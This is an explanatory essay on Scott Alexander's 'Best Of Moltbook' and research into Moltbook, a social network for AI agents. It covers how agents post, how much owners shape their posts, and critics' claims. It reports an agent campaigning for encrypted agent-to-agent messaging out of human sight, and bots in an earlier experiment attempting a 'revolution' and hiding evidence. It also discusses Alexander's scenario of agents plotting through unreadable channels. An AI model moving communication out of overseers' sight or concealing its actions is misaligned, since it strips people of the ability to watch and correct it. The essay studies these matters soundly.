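# Scott Alexander's "Best Of Moltbook": a tour of a social network for AI agents

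## What is Moltbook, and how do AI agents post on it?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander published the essay *Best Of Moltbook* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 30 January 2026. It collects and discusses his favourite posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had opened two days earlier. In a second essay, "Moltbook: After The First Weekend", published on 2 February, he judged how much of the activity was real.

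Moltbook resembles Reddit, but its users are AI agents. They write posts in topic forums called submolts, and comment and vote on each other's posts. People may only read. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind Claude or ChatGPT) connected to tools and files, so it can do things like post online or run code as well as answer questions. Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant by the programmer Peter Steinberger. OpenClaw was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot after trademark trouble with Anthropic, which makes Claude, and later took its present name.

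### From installation to a post

An agent's owner first installs OpenClaw on a computer and leaves it running. The owner chooses the agent's language model and talks to the agent through an ordinary messaging app. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.3 million Moltbook posts, divides the software into three parts. A gateway manages connections and runs the tools. Skills are text files that describe how to do a particular job. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent at intervals so that it can act without a new instruction.

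OpenClaw passes a set of plain-text configuration files to the model when a session begins. *Agent workspace*, a page of OpenClaw's official documentation, lists them. SOUL.md sets the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, AGENTS.md holds its operating instructions, and USER.md describes the owner. MEMORY.md keeps long-term notes, alongside a separate log for each day. The installer supplies templates for the basic files, so an owner can write all of this by hand or hardly any of it.

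An agent with a MEMORY.md file starts its main session with notes from earlier ones, so Zerhoudi and colleagues overstate when they say the agents have no persistent memory between sessions. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, say more accurately that the memory files are optional and carry some context forward, but rarely a full history of what the agent has read.

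To join Moltbook, the owner sends the agent a link to a file on the site, skill.md, and asks it to follow the instructions there. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, copied out the main parts on 30 January. They include commands for downloading the site's other instruction files, opening an account, and reading and writing posts. The agent then gives its owner a "claim link", and the owner confirms ownership with a post on X. The file also has a few lines for the agent to add to HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist it reads whenever the timer goes off. After that the cycle needs nobody at the keyboard:

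1. The timer fires, and OpenClaw sends the model a standing prompt to read HEARTBEAT.md and follow it.
2. If enough time has passed since the last visit, the agent downloads a fresh copy of Moltbook's own heartbeat file.
3. The agent works through that file. It looks at the feed, may comment on something, and may write a post.
4. To publish, it sends the text to Moltbook's programming interface, the channel through which other programs exchange data with the site.
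5. It records the time of the visit and waits for the next heartbeat.

By default, these runs take place in the agent's main session, the same conversation in which the owner gives it work, according to OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat*. The model's input therefore includes the owner's recent requests when it writes a post, which probably explains why so many agents write about their owners and their jobs. An owner can instead choose a fresh session for each run, which leaves out the conversation history and cuts the text the model must process from about 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) to between 2,000 and 5,000.

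Zerhoudi and colleagues found no reward or token for taking part, only encouragement in the instruction file, such as the advice to "be the friend who shows up". They suggest that agents post because language models tend to carry out the instructions in the text they are given, which in this case is a checklist that includes Moltbook.

### How often agents visit

Published figures for the interval range from 20 minutes to more than four hours. Distinguishing between two timers resolves much of the disagreement. The first is OpenClaw's heartbeat, which runs every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for owners who log in with certain Anthropic credentials. Owners can change its frequency or turn it off. The second is a condition in the lines Moltbook adds to the checklist. In the version Willison copied on 30 January, the agent was to visit only if at least four hours had passed since its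 last check. With a 30-minute heartbeat, an agent therefore woke about eight times for each visit to Moltbook.

Schlicht, the site's founder, said at the end of January that agents checked in about every 30 minutes. His figure fits the heartbeat better than it fits the site's own file at the time. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study that uses the timing of posts to look for human involvement, gives the interval as typically four hours or more, but Zerhoudi and colleagues quote a version of the file with a 30-minute condition. They also identified six changes to the site's instructions between 27 January and 9 March, so the most likely explanation is that Moltbook shortened the interval at some point in those weeks.

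Neither number reliably indicates what a given agent did. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding by the researcher Eziz that the four-hour rhythm did not appear reliably in actual posting. This is unsurprising, since an incoming message can also start an OpenClaw agent, and owners can change the schedule. The 20-minute figure comes from researchers who changed it for an experiment. OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat as a separate feature. Its *Heartbeat migration* describes the replacement, an ordinary scheduled job that still runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider sets a different starting interval.

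### Where people shape the text

An agent can post while its owner is asleep, and in that sense it posts by itself. But people influence what it posts at several points, some long before the post and some just before it.

The most distant influence is Moltbook's operators, who write the file that agents download and follow. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced the operators' influence by comparing 41 archived snapshots of the instructions with the record of activity. Hard limits, such as a cap on how often agents could post, changed behaviour at once. Advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until the operators made it an explicit step in the checklist. When they redesigned the heartbeat file at the start of March, daily posts fell by half. A few people can thus change how a very large number of agents behave by editing one document. Willison pointed out on the third day that anyone who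 took over the site could do the same.

Owners have more specific control. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a security study of about 229,000 posts, stresses that files written by people set an agent's beliefs, tone, posting rules and topics. It calls the result "delegated agency", meaning that automated systems carry out human instructions while responding to other agents and to whatever the site shows them. An owner can also replace the site's checklist. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers gave all their agents the same seven-step HEARTBEAT.md, which began by telling them to check notifications and reply to any comments on their own posts. The researchers ran it every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent in a week. The agents acted without supervision across sessions, but the researchers had decided the order of nearly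 everything they did.

Owners can also ask their agents directly to post. Alexander describes a range of prompts that owners must be using. The most open is "Post about whatever you want", which leaves the subject and the wording to the model. A narrower prompt names a topic. At the other extreme, the owner supplies the whole text and the agent only posts it, so a person is the author.

A person can also post without an agent, because Moltbook's programming interface accepts text from any program with a valid account, and the test meant to keep people out is easy to get around. 10a Labs identified two spam campaigns that produced thousands of posts in short bursts, peaking at about 5,000 in a single minute. Speed is therefore poor evidence that a language model generated the posts, though it does rule out a person typing each one by hand.

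In all of these cases, a visitor to the site sees an agent's name above a piece of text. The configuration files stay on the owner's machine, and Li and colleagues note that Moltbook cannot access them there. Usually only the owner can see the instructions behind a post.

### Launch, growth and sale

Matt Schlicht, an American entrepreneur, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he set up OpenClaw on a computer bought for the purpose and named his agent Clawd Clawderberg, a play on the name of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He then described the site he wanted, a version of Reddit where only agents could post directly, and the agent wrote the program. Schlicht has said that he wrote none of the code himself.

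On 30 January, the site's counter showed 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments. Five days after Schlicht began work, it showed 1.5 million agents and more than 124,000 posts in nearly 15,000 submolts. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of agents had passed 1.6 million by 5 February.

These totals are a poor measure of how many agents were in use. Researchers at the security company Wiz, who got into the site's poorly protected database, found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million agents then registered, or nearly ninety agents per owner. One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, said he had directed his own agent to register a million agents.

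Counts of active agents are much lower and agree fairly well. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 accounts that had written at least one post by 9 March. Li and colleagues, who also included commenters, counted 175,021 by 30 March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, last revised in October 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents, with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments between them.

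Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and brought its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. The site now separates agents with a verified human owner from the rest. As of 6 June 2026, 206,839 of its 2,895,874 registered agents were verified, or about one in fourteen.

### AIs in conversation before Moltbook

People already knew a fair amount about how language models behave together, which made all this less surprising. The Reddit format had a precedent in r/SubredditSimulator, a Reddit forum where every poster was a bot imitating the site's human users. Alexander cites it as early proof that programs can imitate Reddit's style, and adds that language models should be especially good at this because Reddit is one of the main sources of their training data.

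Researchers had also seen models form something like a society. In the 2023 Smallville project, a team from Stanford and Google placed 25 agents in a simulated small town and gave each a character to play. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents organised social events and formed relationships that nobody had explicitly programmed. But the designers had given them goals, memories and a social setting that encouraged such behaviour.

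In 2024, a pseudonymous researcher called Janus ran a less orderly experiment, Act I, in which several bots shared conversations with people and with one another. Janus is known for studying how models behave outside their usual role of helpful assistant. According to Platformer, the bots once tried to stage a revolution, then backed out and tried to hide the evidence.

The closest precedents for the mood of Moltbook came from Anthropic. In 2025 the company reported that two copies of Claude, left to talk about whatever they liked, tended to drift into talk of cosmic bliss. Anthropic had also set up a Claude-based agent, Claudius, to run a vending machine, and a second agent, Cash, to keep Claudius on task. The staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". This case is more relevant to Moltbook than the free conversations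 are, because the agents had a job to do and nobody had asked them to talk about themselves.

The writer Adele Lopez described Spiralism, a quasi-religious body of ideas that emerged from conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Unlike in these cases, people carried the messages between models. In Alexander's account, the models converged on Spiralism through their users, who talked to one another on the models' behalf. AIs therefore shared religious language before there was any site where they could post for themselves.

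Given this record, a forum full of Claude-based agents discussing consciousness was roughly what one should have expected, and Platformer says Claude's known tendency is probably why the subject is popular there. That explanation fits imperfectly, because the drift Anthropic observed built up over long exchanges between two models, whereas an agent on Moltbook leaves a comment or two and returns to its work. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, most threads never get beyond a first layer of comments. Training data, the wording of the site's instructions and owners' wishes could each produce the same subject matter without any such drift.

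Moltbook's mixture of agents had no real precedent. Earlier experiments used a handful of models in settings that researchers had arranged. Moltbook brought together tens of thousands of agents with different owners and files and real work in progress, so an agent could post about a bug it had been fixing that afternoon.

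## What did Scott Alexander find, and what did he make of it?

*Best Of Moltbook* consists mostly of screenshots of posts Alexander enjoyed, each with a line or two of commentary. He keeps most of his arguments for the end. He wrote part of it at half past three in the morning and stopped browsing when the site became too slow to use comfortably. He presents the posts only as his favourites from a forum that was about two days old.

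### The posts he chose

In the most-upvoted post at the time, an agent explained how it had turned a doctor's newsletter into a podcast. Other agents called this "Brilliant", "fantastic" and "solid work". Alexander describes it as a workmanlike coding task, handled well. Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the essay in *Welcome to Moltbook*, thought the podcast sounded cool but noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could do the same job.

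Second place went to a post in Chinese about context compression, which shortens an agent's record of its earlier work when the record grows too long for the model to read at once. The agent found it "embarrassing" to keep forgetting things, and admitted that it had opened a second Moltbook account after forgetting the first. It listed its ways of coping and asked for better ones. About half the replies were in Chinese and half in English, with one in Indonesian. Alexander thought the choice of language was close to arbitrary, with some models following the language of the post and others keeping to their default. *How Agents Are Solving the Memory Problem* (Specter, 2026), published the same day on a site written by AI agents, names the agent as XiaoZhuang and adds that it had repeated itself and frustrated its owner.

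Alexander's favourite among the posts on consciousness seems to have been "The Same River Twice", in which an agent called Pith describes being switched from one language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to another, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Alexander writes that people ask each other what they would have done as Napoleon, then argue about what it would mean for "me" to "be" Napoleon. He suggests that Pith's post might be the nearest anyone will get to a report from a soul moved into a different brain. He then asks where Pith got its view that Kimi is "sharper, faster, [and] more literal". It might have read some person's opinion, noticed a change in its own output, or felt the difference from the inside. Alexander does not choose, though he grants that "the smart money" is on play and confabulation (an invented account that the speaker believes). Noticing a change in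 output would require nothing mysterious, because an agent's files stay in place when its model changes, and the new model can compare its own sentences with the old one's.

Posts like Pith's were a small part of the site. In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) searched the first twelve days of Moltbook for the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after every plank has been replaced. She found it in 858 of about 2.1 million posts and comments, or one in 2,500. A search for a single phrase will miss most discussion of identity, but the figure helps correct the impression given by a selection of Alexander's favourites.

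The first comment under Pith's post came from AI-Noon, the agent that had replied in Indonesian, and gave an Islamic perspective. Its owner, Ainun Najib, used it to make mathematics animations and to remind his family to pray five times a day. When another agent wrote that it felt it had a sister, AI-Noon replied that this probably counted as real kinship under Islamic jurisprudence. Alexander sees no evidence that AI-Noon has a religion, but he thinks its job had put it in "an Islamic frame of mind" and so given it a distinct personality related to its owner's, at least until its context changed.

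Lewis's research suggests that the personality was more stable than that. AI-Noon wrote in its introduction that its files contained Sufi wisdom texts as well as prayer reminders, so the frame of mind would return with every session. AI-Noon also reasoned with this material. In one comment it described the *isnad*, the chain of narrators by which Islamic scholars authenticate a saying of the Prophet, as an early error-correction protocol in which scholars checked each narrator's character and memory and flagged the weak links.

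One agent adopted an error as a pet, and Alexander's only comment is an exclamation mark. Zalmanson, a professor at Tel Aviv University, explains in *The Bot Who Mistook His Glitch For A Pet* that the "pet" was a recurring glitch in the agent's own behaviour. The agent named it, then invited others to share theirs. Zalmanson attributes the post to the format, arguing that a language model placed in a feed with upvotes starts to write as people do on social media, and that readers then mistake a technical fault told as a story for a need or a yearning. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten reached a similar view from the picture the agent had posted. The pet had a large head, wavering eyes and a childlike expression, which move people because we evolved to protect infants. An AI has no obvious reason to share that instinct, so the commenter thought imitation was the simpler explanation. That is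 a good argument against reading affection into the drawing, but it doesn't show whether the glitch existed, which the owner could have settled by looking at the agent's logs.

Other posts resembled the less charming things people write on social networks. One agent analysed what the top ten posts had in common. Alexander calls this genre "optimizationslop" ("slop" is a common insult for worthless AI-generated text) and says he finds it reassuring that any intelligence with a social network will sink to it.

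An agent called Rune founded a submolt named the Claw Republic, announced it as the "first government & society of molts", and wrote a manifesto for it. Alexander quotes about a third of the manifesto. He says he is rooting for Rune because he did exactly the same thing when he first discovered social media. He gives no evidence that the republic ever governed anything, and a manifesto is easy for a language model to write. Agents on m/agentlegaladvice posted what looked like complaints against their owners.

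Some agents complained that people were writing many of the posts. Alexander calls such posts "humanslop" and jokes that the agents should try Pangram, a program for detecting AI-written text, but he takes the complaint seriously. He argues that comments arrived too fast for people to have written them all, but that any particularly interesting post might have started with a person. This is a problem for a list of the most interesting posts, since owners who want attention have good reason to help their agents write them. The network analysis *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites him for the general point that public traces alone cannot show whether a person prompted an agent or the agent acted on its own initiative.

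### How he checked them

Alexander first tested Moltbook by having his own agent, a copy of Claude, take part. It wrote comments "pretty similar to all the others", so he concluded that Moltbook was "not trivially made-up". The test shows that a Claude-based agent, asked to join in, will write this kind of comment without anyone supplying the words, but it doesn't show who prompted any other post. A new agent also reads the feed before it writes, so its comments may resemble the others because it is copying them, a possibility Alexander does not discuss.

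The content of the agent's comment is better evidence than its style. The agent was responding to a post about the gap between sessions, and it related the subject to its current job, debugging files for a mod (a modification to existing software, usually a game) that Alexander was making. Alexander could check this account against the agent's actual work, and he prints it without correction.

He tried to do the same for strangers' agents. One of them, writing about its struggle not to produce slop, described a particular tweet. Alexander found the tweet and concluded that the agent "seems to be describing a real experience". The agent didn't make up the tweet, but its owner could have shown it the tweet or asked for a post about it, and the agent's reported reaction can't be checked. Finding the tweet also doesn't show that other posts are true. Tech Brew (2026) reported that in another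 viral post an agent had hallucinated a conversation with its owner.

The strangest case came from m/blesstheirhearts, Alexander's favourite submolt. An agent called Emma told a story about its owner that it dated to the previous year. Alexander doubted it because the software had come out only at the end of December, and several agents in the comments were also sceptical. Emma replied that its owner had posted about the episode on r/ClaudeAI, a Reddit forum for Claude's users. Alexander found the eight-month-old comment, which also called the assistant Emma, under a question about the most unexpected way AI had helped people.

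So nobody had made the story up for Moltbook, but OpenClaw did not exist eight months earlier, by either Alexander's release date or Lewis's, which is late November. Whatever helped the owner in the spring of 2025 was a different program, probably running on an older model. Alexander wondered whether Emma was an earlier model that had somehow carried over, or whether the owner had suggested the post, and said he was baffled. A more mundane explanation, consistent with what is known about the software, is that the owner put the story in the agent's memory file. The agent would then treat it as part of its own past and retell it in the first person. The Reddit comment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it is only one person's word that the events happened.

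In two other cases he relied on what the owners said. Najib had tweeted that his agent met another Indonesian's agent on the site and made the introduction, which suggests that he approved of AI-Noon's posting and that it had a small effect outside the site. The second owner, apparently one of OpenClaw's developers, was asked whether his agent's account of a problem was true and answered, "We don't talk about it".

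Finally, Alexander checked whether the submolts, which were appearing at several a minute, were real. He suspected that the site's founder had set an AI to generate funny ones in bulk. He read the welcome posts, saw that they came from many different agents, and decided that the submolts were real "unless the conspiracy goes really deep". This is his weakest inference, because it assumes that different account names belong to different owners, and one owner could register many agents. He had better evidence in one case, where a person said that their agent had started the lobster-themed religion Crustafarianism "while I slept".

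### Agents that play themselves

In his most original argument, Alexander concedes that simpler bots had imitated Reddit convincingly years before, but he sees one advance in Moltbook. Its agents are "playing themselves", meaning that each one simulates an AI agent with the experiences and preferences it has actually had. He then asks whether a sufficiently faithful portrayal of oneself eventually becomes a true self, and leaves the question open. Latent Space's *[AINews] Moltbook*, a digest of discussion among AI developers, records another observer's claim that the agents are playing themselves, based on their use of tools and their shared history.

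Lewis argues for the factual half. Deployed models do not learn from use, and she found no sign that any major developer had released a retrained model between Moltbook's launch and 5 February. Most models then in use had not been trained on anything about OpenClaw, and none could have been trained on anything about Moltbook. So when an agent in those first days wrote accurately about its memory files or the site, it must have drawn on its files and what it had just read.

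In 2024 Lewis created a character on Butterflies, an app where AI characters posted to a feed, and told it to apply existentialist philosophy to itself. It posted pictures of a brooding metal figure in a beret. Within hours it was acting like a film villain, an all-powerful AI bent on destroying cities. When Lewis pointed out that it could not write even the simplest program, it did not treat this as evidence about itself. That character was playing a stock part, whereas an OpenClaw agent has something specific to draw on, such as a log of yesterday's work or a notice that it has run out of its allowance.

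But people also wrote some of the character the agents play. OpenClaw's template for the identity file tells the agent that filling it in is "the start of figuring out who you are", and the template for SOUL.md, in the version Lewis read later in 2026, opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." She thinks the posts' musing tone comes more from lines like these than from the philosophy in the training data, since people who discuss philosophy online mostly argue. If she is right, an agent's references to its work can be true even though its wonder at its own existence comes partly from the templates, so "playing themselves" describes the facts in the posts better than the mood.

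The same mixture explains why Alexander refuses to classify the site. He says it straddles the line between AIs imitating a social network and AIs having one, and calls it "a perfectly bent mirror where everyone can see what they want". Both descriptions can be true at once, because an agent may write a friendly greeting only because such greetings are common on Reddit, and another agent can still read it and act on it. Najib's introduction seems to have happened this way.

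### Tips, and talk that people can read

Agents working on the same project will need to talk to each other, and Alexander expects a private workplace chat like Slack to be enough for that. He is less sure that a place where all agents can talk to each other would be useful. Moltbook's agents appeared to exchange tips and workflows, but he could not tell whether the exchange was real or simulated. He questioned why one agent would know a trick that another did not, since most of them ran on the same model.

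One possible answer is that the agents learn different things at work. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) stresses that they have outside jobs as personal assistants and coding tools, which makes useful tips possible, and compares them to programmers who use the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow while holding jobs. The thread on memory is less encouraging, because much of its advice amounted to using OpenClaw as its makers intended. The remedies that Specter collected from it include a daily log file, a curated MEMORY.md for the long term, and a rule to write things down before continuing. OpenClaw already provides the first two as standard. In his Astral Codex Ten follow-up, Alexander described an agent that thanked another for a workflow that it said had ended its weeks of debate over software design. Agents of its kind had existed for only a few weeks, and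 he judged that it was making this up.

His argument about oversight, which does not depend on whether the tips were any good, comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario he helped write about how advanced AI might develop. He names the way AI agents communicate as one of the key differences between the scenario's better and worse branches. In the worse branch, the agents at a fictional company, OpenBrain, exchange activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it runs. People cannot read these, so the agents can plot with little chance of discovery. In the better branch, the agents have to write to each other in something like Slack, where staff can watch them, get an idea of their personalities, and stop misbehaviour while it is still minor. Alexander saw Moltbook as the first large-scale experiment in AI society, and so as a preview of what such staff might see.

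The comparison holds for the medium, because Alexander could follow the agents' conversations, even those in Chinese, with only a translation program. But he couldn't tell whether a grievance posted on m/agentlegaladvice was a warning sign, a joke, or something the owner had requested. OpenBrain's staff would be better able to tell, because a company running its own agents can look up their instructions and logs. They would also need the agents to keep using the readable channel. On 29 January, in a post titled "The most interesting agent conversations will be the ones you never see", an agent called eudaemon_0 was already campaigning for agents to exchange encrypted messages through an app its owner had built.

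### Slop, delusion and sincerity

Alexander hoped that the first big newspaper article on Moltbook would change some minds about AI writing. He says most AI-generated text people see is "insipid LinkedIn idiocy", but he blames the people who ask for it. Without those people, the models write differently, as Claudius and Cash did in their overnight chats. He finds the result fascinating whether or not it means anything.

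Alexander's examples only partly support this. Pith's post reads nothing like LinkedIn, but the study of what top posts share and the replies congratulating the podcast-maker do, even though nobody is known to have asked for them. Mowshowitz agreed that "The Same River Twice" was probably the best of its kind, but found the consciousness posts in general less strange than what earlier experiments had produced and much closer to ordinary bad AI writing. Without the LinkedIn user, models seem to write a wider range of posts, but not much better ones on average. Because Alexander was picking favourites, he was bound to see the top of that range.

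He also expected the site to harm some readers. He predicted that once newspapers quoted the posts, there would be new subtypes of "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusional beliefs that develop or deepen through conversations with a chatbot. He joked that he had probably caught five or six of them himself while writing. He reasoned that researchers had seen such behaviour from AIs in controlled experiments, but now anybody could watch it on a public website. A commenter on the blog made the point seriously, noting that people had already harmed themselves, some fatally, in cases where a belief that an AI was conscious seems to have played a part. Alexander gives no evidence that Moltbook had this effect on anyone. His fear is also in some tension with his hope for the newspapers, because he wants the posts to move readers but worries that they will move some too far.

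Alexander calls the agents "a bizarre and beautiful new lifeform" but says he is making no claim about their consciousness or moral worth. He adds that butterflies probably have little of either and are still bizarre and beautiful.

Alexander asked his own agent whether its posts were genuine or merely imitated people. "Honestly, I think it's some mixture, and I'm not entirely sure of the proportions," it replied. It said that something about the post on gaps between sessions had seemed to resonate, because the instance of it that was fixing his files would itself soon end. It could not say whether this was real interest, a very good simulation of interest, or something in between. Alexander includes the reply but doesn't treat it as evidence, because the agent's account of its posts is no easier to interpret than the posts themselves.

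## What did critics object to, and how much of it came from humans?

Critics of Moltbook objected that the posts were nothing new, that the models were replaying their training data, and that people were behind the posts. These three objections are easy to confuse. Of the critics discussed here, only Zvi Mowshowitz responded directly to Alexander's essay. The others wrote about the site and the excitement over it.

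### Nothing new

Alexander had written that Moltbook surprised him even though he knew about earlier experiments in which AIs talked to each other. In *Welcome to Moltbook*, Mowshowitz quoted the passage and disagreed. The posts looked "normal and imitative and performative" to him, and the main surprise was how many were boring. About a third of the messages were duplicates.

Alexander and Mowshowitz were partly judging different content. Mowshowitz first looked at the site on 31 January, a day after Alexander's essay, and by then people promoting cryptocurrencies were taking over the top posts. He admitted that he had not written down any predictions beforehand. He thought that most of the site was real, that the most viral posts were the most likely to be fake, and that an experiment on this scale was valuable even if no single event in it surprised him.

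Some readers of the essay had the opposite reaction. One, Deiseach, wrote that if the agents were approaching consciousness, people should "kill them now". Another, GKC, had gone from seeing AI as a threat worth monitoring to "dear God, what have we done?" To GKC, the agents seemed to be examining their own minds, weighing their duties to their owners and complaining about their memories, all on their own initiative. Alexander told Deiseach he was surprised that someone sceptical of AI safety would be frightened when AIs behaved "in a cute and relatable way". He added that perhaps it made sense in retrospect, though his own reasoning was very different. In that reply, he did not address GKC's premise that the agents acted on their own initiative, which other critics disputed.

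### Replayed training data

Willison, who had called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet, was skeptical of the agents' talk of conspiracy. He told the New York Times that the bots were getting one another to talk like the machines in classic science fiction, which makes up a good deal of language models' training data.

Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026), in *Moltbook Is Pure "AI" Hype*, explain the mechanism more fully. A chatbot produces text in response to text, and its training data include Reddit, so input that looks like a Reddit thread leads to output that looks like Reddit replies. The data also contain many conversations, so the replies use "I" and "my". Muldowney and colleagues call the result "at best interactive fiction" and argue that readers themselves supply the appearance of intelligence.

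Alexander himself had made the point about Reddit, so they agree on the mechanism. The objection works well against anyone who takes a post about consciousness as evidence of consciousness. It explains less about accurate posts on an agent's own work because, as Lewis argued, those had to draw on the agent's files. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that for many questions it matters only that AIs act as if they have goals, not whether they really do.

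### People behind the posts

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, found that several of the most viral screenshots traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Platformer lists other fakes, including a post in which an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details.

In the best-known case, Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, shared a post calling for private spaces where people could not watch the bots. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it, and described the site as "AI theater". Yet the agent eudaemon_0 told Karpathy that it had written "that post about E2E encryption", apparently the same one. It credited its success on the site to working with its owner "every step of the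 way". If the agent's account is accurate, a person and an agent produced the post together.

*On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a broader claim from the same MIT Technology Review article, that even posts written by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy". One expert in the article said that nothing happens on the site "without explicit human direction". This is right about setting up an agent but too strong about posting, because the heartbeat can prompt a post that nobody asked for that day. Stewart was more careful, telling Fortune that some of the content came from AI and some was a "middle thing", written by AI on a topic a person had suggested. He also stressed that agents able to act autonomously are "not science fiction".

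Posing as an agent was easy. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* reports that Reece Rogers of Wired tested this by infiltrating the site. Outsiders could also take over existing agents. Wiz's researchers got into the site's poorly protected database, which exposed 35,000 email addresses, private messages and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which work like passwords for programs. Anyone with an agent's token could post under its name, and outsiders could also change existing posts. Moltbook has since fixed the flaw, but posts from the first few days may not have come from the agent named on them or from its owner.

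Wiz counted only about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents and concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The count doesn't show who wrote the posts, since a bot in a fleet can still generate its own text. The fleets also look much smaller among agents that posted. In the first two weeks, 55,932 agents posted, and they had at least 18,651 owners, or about three agents per owner.

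Alexander gave two reasons to think the comments did come from AI agents. They were posted quickly, and his own agent wrote similar ones. Platformer cited his agent test, along with the number of posts, as a reason to think that bots generated much of the site. Together, these are good evidence that people did not type most of Moltbook, but they don't show how much of the content owners told their agents to write.

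A few people with scripts can also produce a large volume of comments. On 5 February, four accounts posted nearly all of their 131,399 comments, about a third of all comments collected up to then. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

### Can timing reveal a person's hand?

These figures on posting accounts and floods come from *The Moltbook Illusion*, in which Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to measure human influence across the whole site. An agent that only follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, which an owner disrupts by telling it to post right away.

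Ning Li measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts (how far they tend to lie from their mean) divided by the mean. If an agent posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient is 0.7 ÷ 4, or about 0.18. An agent with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean, but its standard deviation is about 5.2, so its coefficient is 1.3.

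Only 9,838 agents had the five posts needed to be scored. The study counts agents with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Among the scored agents, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between.

The coefficient may not measure human influence. If it did, one might expect agents that post at irregular times to advertise more, or to more often have owners with throwaway accounts on X. The study found neither. Timing's association with both the content and the ownership signals was 0.04, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Ning Li takes this to mean that the three signals capture different kinds of human involvement. That is possible, but one would also see this result if timing had little to do with people.

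Regular timing also doesn't rule out a leading prompt. An owner can write "argue that humans are obsolete" in a configuration file and never touch the agent again, and it will look autonomous. An agent with no such instruction will look human-influenced if its computer sleeps at night or if it often decides not to post.

Another problem is that the site's shutdown at the start of February probably inflated the 54.8% figure. The study gives the shutdown's length as about 44 hours, although the exact times it lists are 68 hours apart. Even using 44 hours, an agent that posted every four hours, with ten such gaps and one gap for the shutdown, would have a coefficient of about 1.5. The method would therefore class it as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown.

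Li relies on this shutdown as the main check on the method. Moltbook reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li writes in one passage that human-influenced agents returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. Elsewhere, Li writes that agents running on their heartbeats resumed "before human operators re-engaged", and uses this to explain why 47.9% of agents look autonomous between 3 and 6 February. The two accounts contradict each other, and the second also conflicts with the reset. The paper, dated 12 February, replaced an earlier version that covered only ten days. Li finished it in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

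The study concludes that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. This may be true, but the study provides very little evidence for it. Li searched for the first post on each of six themes, and could score only four of the accounts responsible on the timing of their posts. None of the four scored below 0.5, the range that would mark them as clearly autonomous. But only 15.3% of all scored agents fell in that range, so four agents picked at random would all score 0.5 or higher about half the time.

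Li also points out that the themes became rarer after the shutdown. Hostility to humans fell most, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, which Li attributes to owners who did not come back. But talk of "my human" also fell almost fourfold, and Li traces that phrase to the site's own instructions. We therefore can't tell from a drop alone whether a theme came from owners or from the site's instructions.

### Who founded Crustafarianism?

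The lobster religion shows how little the available evidence can settle about how much came from humans. On 30 January rk, who owns the agent that founded it, posted on X that "my ai agent built a religion while i slept". In the post, which PC Gamer reproduces, rk said they gave the agent access to Moltbook and woke up to 43 prophets, and that the agent had also written a theology and built a website.

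When Alexander added the claim to his first essay, he wrote that individual AIs really were behind such projects if rk was telling the truth. Three days later, in his second essay for Astral Codex Ten, he doubted rk's account because the religion had lasted so long. Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind many of the agents, had a time horizon of about four hours, meaning that it completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Four hours is enough to invent a religion and write its manifesto. Most projects on Moltbook stopped there, but Crustafarianism was still going after three days. Alexander suspected that rk was guiding the agent or had given it a standing prompt such as "keep working at this religion". He called this a guess "without conclusive evidence".

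Ning Li dates the first post to 20:40 UTC on 29 January. It announced that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 prophet seats remained. Li classifies the account as irregular and thinks the absurd tone and exact numbers suggest a human writer. Language models can easily write this way, so the style is weak evidence. The irregular classification describes the account's posts over two weeks and can't show who wrote this one. The time of posting doesn't help either, since it was afternoon in New York and the middle of the night in India.

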